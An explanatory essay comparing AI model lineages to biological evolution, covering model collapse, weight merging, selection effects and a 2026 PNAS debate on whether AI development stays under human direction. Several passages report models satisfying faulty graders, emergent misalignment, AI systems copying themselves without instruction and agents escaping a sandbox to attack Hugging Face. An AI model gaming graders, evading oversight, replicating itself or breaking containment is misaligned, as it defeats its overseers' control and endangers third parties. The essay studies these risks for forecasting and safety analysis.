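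Training on a model's own unselected outputs resembles genetic drift, the random change in how common gene variants are. Gilestro represented a model's knowledge as a list of items, each with a probability, and had each new model learn from $n$ samples of the previous model's output. Diversity $H$ is the probability that two randomly drawn items differ. After $t$ generations, its expected value is:

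$$E[H_t]=H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

With 200 samples per generation, half the diversity is lost after about 138 generations. This prediction is exact for a simulated learner that copies the observed frequencies, but real networks did not match it. Two kinds of sequence-generating network gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost diversity more slowly. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. When trained on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from 30 kinds of digit to one within 15 generations.

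Adding real data has the same effect as immigration into a small population. If each generation also receives a small minority of $m$ real samples, diversity settles at about $2m/(2m+1)$ of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however many generated samples there are. The image generator needed more real data than the formula predicts, but making 10% of its data real preserved all 30 kinds of digit.

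Rare items need much more real data. If an item appears in one real example in 10,000, adding 10,000 real examples per generation gives it only a 63% chance of appearing among them in any one generation. A measure of average diversity could stay high while a lineage loses a rare skill. The number of relevant examples in each round is a better basis for forecasting such a skill than their share of the data.

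Training a new model on the average of several parents' outputs resembles blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are a mixture of their parents. In 1867, Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin's theory that blending would dilute any rare advantage until it disappeared. Suppose one of four models gives a certain answer 1% of the time and the others never do. The answer has a 2.4% chance of appearing in ten training outputs from one randomly chosen parent, and a 2.5% chance in ten from the average of all four. With 1,000 outputs, the chances are 25% and 92%. Averaging is therefore much more likely to preserve the answer than choosing one parent, but only when the answer is common enough to appear several times in the training outputs.

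Merging the weights of specialist models can produce a model that scores higher than any of them. Gilestro trained three specialists from the same Qwen2.5 base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then averaged their weights. Merged models scored 0.65 against 0.59 for the best specialist at 0.5 billion parameters, and 0.87 against 0.81 at 7 billion. A different base model, SmolLM2, gave a similar result. This resembles the Fisher–Muller effect in biology, in which sexual reproduction combines useful gene variants that arose in separate lineages.

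The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, where the merged 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist, because averaging had diluted each specialist's skill. Sending each question to the right specialist raised the score to 0.50. A forecast based on a single model's training curve would miss both kinds of gain, although anyone with several open-weight specialists could try combining them.

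Gilestro also followed three lineages for six generations and compared several rules for merging. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation, with some practice on old ones.

| Rule | Final average score on six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge up to generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
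| Always merge with another lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages refused merges more often in later generations, whatever their partners could add. This contradicted one of the predictions from biology, since Gilestro had expected lineages to refuse merges when their partners had little new to add. Replacing the weakest lineage with a copy of the strongest raised early scores but hardly changed final scores.

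Biological lineages can drift so far apart that they no longer produce healthy offspring, even if every change was harmless in the lineage where it arose. Gilestro found no such effect in models. Two small image classifiers that had learned different classes could each handle only half the task, but a model made by averaging them scored 0.955, even after they had trained separately for 6.4 times as long as their shared starting model had trained. Merging failed only when the two models had learned contradictory answers. As the share of contradictory labels rose, the merged classifier's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Language models taught opposite conventions for the same questions showed a similar failure.

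This suggests that we can forecast whether a merge will work by asking both models the same questions and counting their disagreements. Across 39 pairs of specialists, this count had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the damage from merging, and about 0.35 to 0.40 when Gilestro predicted each type of pair from the others. The similarity of the models' weight changes first looked like a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.60, but that fell to 0.03 once Gilestro added pairs that shared training data without contradicting each other. A predictor can therefore look good only because the experiment varied two causes together.

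### Four proposed likenesses

Diminishing returns are the most obvious similarity, but part of the slowdown in model scores comes from the percentage scale. In Zhang's stricter lineage, the gain per round fell 61%, from 3.7 points in the first round to an average of 1.4 in the last three. Measured in the log-odds of a right answer, the gain fell only 43%. Bacterial fitness has no maximum of 100%, so its slowdown has other causes.

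The later parts of the curves also differ. Average fitness in Lenski's bacteria was still rising after 60,000 generations, whereas the self-trained R-Zero model had fallen well below its starting score by round ten. Unlike bacteria, which can't fool the environment that selects them, a model can satisfy a faulty grader. In one of Gilestro's simulations, a population selected partly for agreement with its own members got stuck far below the best possible result if nothing else checked its answers. Forecasters can therefore use biology to predict that gains will slow, but not that scores will keep rising.

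Microbial populations often reach similar fitness through different mutations, and replicate models can likewise reach similar scores with different weights. But different weights don't necessarily mean different abilities, because a network's internal units can swap places without changing what it computes. Gilestro took two networks trained from different random starts and rearranged the units of one to match the other. Averaging their weights raised the error by 0.04 before the rearrangement and by 0.001 after it.

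Differences in behaviour are better evidence for the comparison between fine-tuning and selection, because in both fields current performance alone can be a poor guide to the next gain. Replicates with similar total scores can differ on individual questions, and models matched on accuracy have responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning. Similarly, Batarseh and colleagues found that bacterial strains with similar fitness in the cold later improved by different amounts.

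Side effects of fine-tuning resemble correlated responses in breeding. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a line relating unsafe advice on one subject to unsafe advice on another, and this line works much like a breeder's estimate of how one trait changes with another. But breeders can make that estimate from data on relatives before they select, whereas using the line requires a measurement after fine-tuning.

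Traits can also change by chance when nothing selects for them. In Hintze's small models, the traits under selection adapted and the rest drifted. Replicate runs can distinguish drift from linkage, because a trait linked to a selected one should move in the same direction in most runs, while a drifting trait should move in different directions. Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals usually look like linked changes, since their direction is more consistent than their size.

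There is much less evidence that models make rare jumps that depend on their history, as the bacteria that evolved to use citrate did. Zhao and colleagues found two clusters of scores, which shows that chance can decide whether a run succeeds, but not that earlier rounds made success possible. To test whether history matters, researchers would have to replay a lineage from several saved stages, as Blount did with the bacteria. If a jump appeared in none of 20 restarts from an early stage and in six of 20 from a later one, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.02.

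Gilestro ran a related test on the collapse of lineages that always merged. Two skills with contradictory answer formats arrived in the first two generations in some runs and in the last two in others. The lineages began to collapse in generation 5 when the contradictory skills came early, and in generation 4 when they came late, before those skills had arrived. The timing of these skills therefore didn't determine when the collapse began, but something that builds up over the generations apparently did.

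### Four differences

Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas gradient training calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. For a model with a million parameters, a small random step typically changes the error about a thousandth as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and it is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. Following the gradient therefore makes progress within a training run smoother and easier to forecast. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also lists improvement by design as one reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. But gradients lead only towards what the training rewards, so if the grader is faulty, forecasts of its score may remain accurate while forecasts of the intended skill fail.

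Developers can save a model at any stage, copy it exactly and train it again. Microbiologists can freeze samples too, but breeders can't restore an earlier herd. Saved copies help forecasters by letting them rerun training from the same point. They also let developers discard failed rounds, so the best saved score never falls, apart from testing noise. In Gilestro's experiment, allowing lineages to keep the unchanged parent was enough to prevent the collapse. But someone seeking a dangerous capability can rerun a stage many times and keep the best result, which a forecast for a typical run would underestimate.

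New data can enter a lineage in any round. In Dalla Riva's theory, how strongly the data distinguish two states is an average over the old and new data:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\sigma^2_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of new data. If the old data never distinguish the states, $\sigma^2_{\text{old}}$ is zero, and even a small share of new data that do distinguish them makes the total positive. A model may then have to learn something that no earlier round required. Known additions of real data help a forecaster because they make a collapse less likely, but unknown additions make extrapolation from earlier rounds unreliable. Additions can also come from outside the lineage, such as a stronger model's answers or a newly published collection of proteins.

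A developer can change the selection criterion between fine-tuning rounds. Breeders can do this too, as in the Illinois maize experiment, but Lenski's bacteria evolved in a constant environment. Changing the criterion makes earlier gains less useful for predicting later ones. A developer who has planned the change can include it in a forecast, but an outsider who sees only the released models usually can't.

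### Breeding or open-ended evolution

In 2026, biologists and philosophers debated in PNAS whether AI development might escape this kind of human direction. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. In ecosystem-style digital evolution experiments, even very simple programs have evolved cheating, parasitism and deception.

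Müller and colleagues think that breeding AI systems is risky too. Animal breeders selected for traits such as milk yield, which didn't help the animals escape human control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a model deceive people or avoid their control. Imperfect control could make this worse, because the systems that survive would be those best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

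In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that AI development is still domestication. Developers, customers and regulators all want obedient and helpful systems, and companies retrain models that appear deceptive. Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code, as a step towards an ecosystem, but even it reproduces according to scores on tests that people chose. Boudry also points out that decades of selecting chess computers for better play have not made them harder to control. However, chess programs cannot use their skill outside the game, so they are weak evidence about systems that can write software and use the internet.

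Boudry's position builds on earlier work with the philosopher Simon Friederich. According to the abstract printed in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), evolution becomes less typically Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents. Boudry and Friederich do agree that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's argument with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that people can judge complex AI systems only by their visible behaviour and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests. Müller et al. also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They accept that this ability did not come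 from evolution but argue that it could allow an ecosystem scenario to begin.

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits, without understanding the underlying genetics. This is a good reply to the claim that selection can't work without such understanding. It doesn't resolve the concern about rare failures, because a dog that fails once in 10,000 situations can do far less damage than a widely used AI system that fails equally often.

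If Boudry is right, forecasters should begin with what people want from a model, because those preferences determine which traits improve. Boudry notes that many independent breeders produced many kinds of dog. This implies that open-weight models could also have many kinds of descendants, some of which people will train for attacks. Both sides therefore expect capabilities useful for misuse to grow where people select for them, and they disagree mainly about whether models will also become harder to control.

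If Müller and colleagues are right, past success at controlling models is weaker evidence that control will continue. Selection for ability could change how well the tests work, so a forecaster can't assume that the grader accepts the same share of safe models, and the same share of unsafe ones, in every round. In an ecosystem, nobody would choose the selection criterion in advance. A forecaster might still expect greater resistance to removal, but could say little about how that resistance would arise. Boudry likewise thinks it would be very hard to predict which uncontrolled systems would cause trouble.

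Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction is hard to use without measurements. They propose checking whether a system can create new instances, preserve changes, produce variation, respond to selection and act on its environment. They also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of adapters, merges, reward models and other components. They don't test these proposals, but lineage records could improve forecasts, since GPT-5.6 Sol predicted loss curves much better when it could see similar earlier runs.

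### Fine-tuning as gain-of-function research

Some people have asked whether research that makes AI models more dangerous deserves the same caution as gain-of-function research on viruses. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss closely parallels the bird flu experiments, because both were done to warn of a danger before it appeared elsewhere.

The case for advance warning is stronger for open-weight models than for viruses. A wild virus may differ from the laboratory strain, but anyone who downloads gpt-oss starts with the same weights that OpenAI tested. Other people may still use different data or better methods, so the test gives only a lower bound on the capability they could reach.

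One objection is that the comparison gives no clear boundary for regulating AI training. Officials can ask whether an experiment will make a particular virus more transmissible. But hacking skill depends heavily on general programming skill, so a rule for all training that might "reasonably" increase hacking skill would cover much ordinary AI development. A narrower rule, for training that deliberately targets dangerous skills, would miss gains from general training. It would also apply mostly to safety tests, because malicious users are unlikely to ask for permission.

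Accidents would also differ, because a virus can spread from person to person, while a file of model weights does nothing until someone runs it. Hintze adds that current large models need so much computing power that their covert spread would be easy to detect. But containment can still fail, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Leaked weights would be impossible to recall, but their capabilities would stay the same until someone trained them further or gave them better tools, whereas an escaped virus can keep evolving by itself.

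In the PNAS debate, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved naturally for a very long time, whereas people have controlled AI's development throughout. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the possible routes to such a pandemic were known beforehand and stricter regulation could have limited them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes, and notes that many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely pandemic threat.

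Rules based on expected danger would also miss surprises in AI. A developer who trains a model to find software flaws can expect its hacking skill to improve, but before 2025 a reviewer would have had little reason to expect emergent misalignment from training on insecure code.
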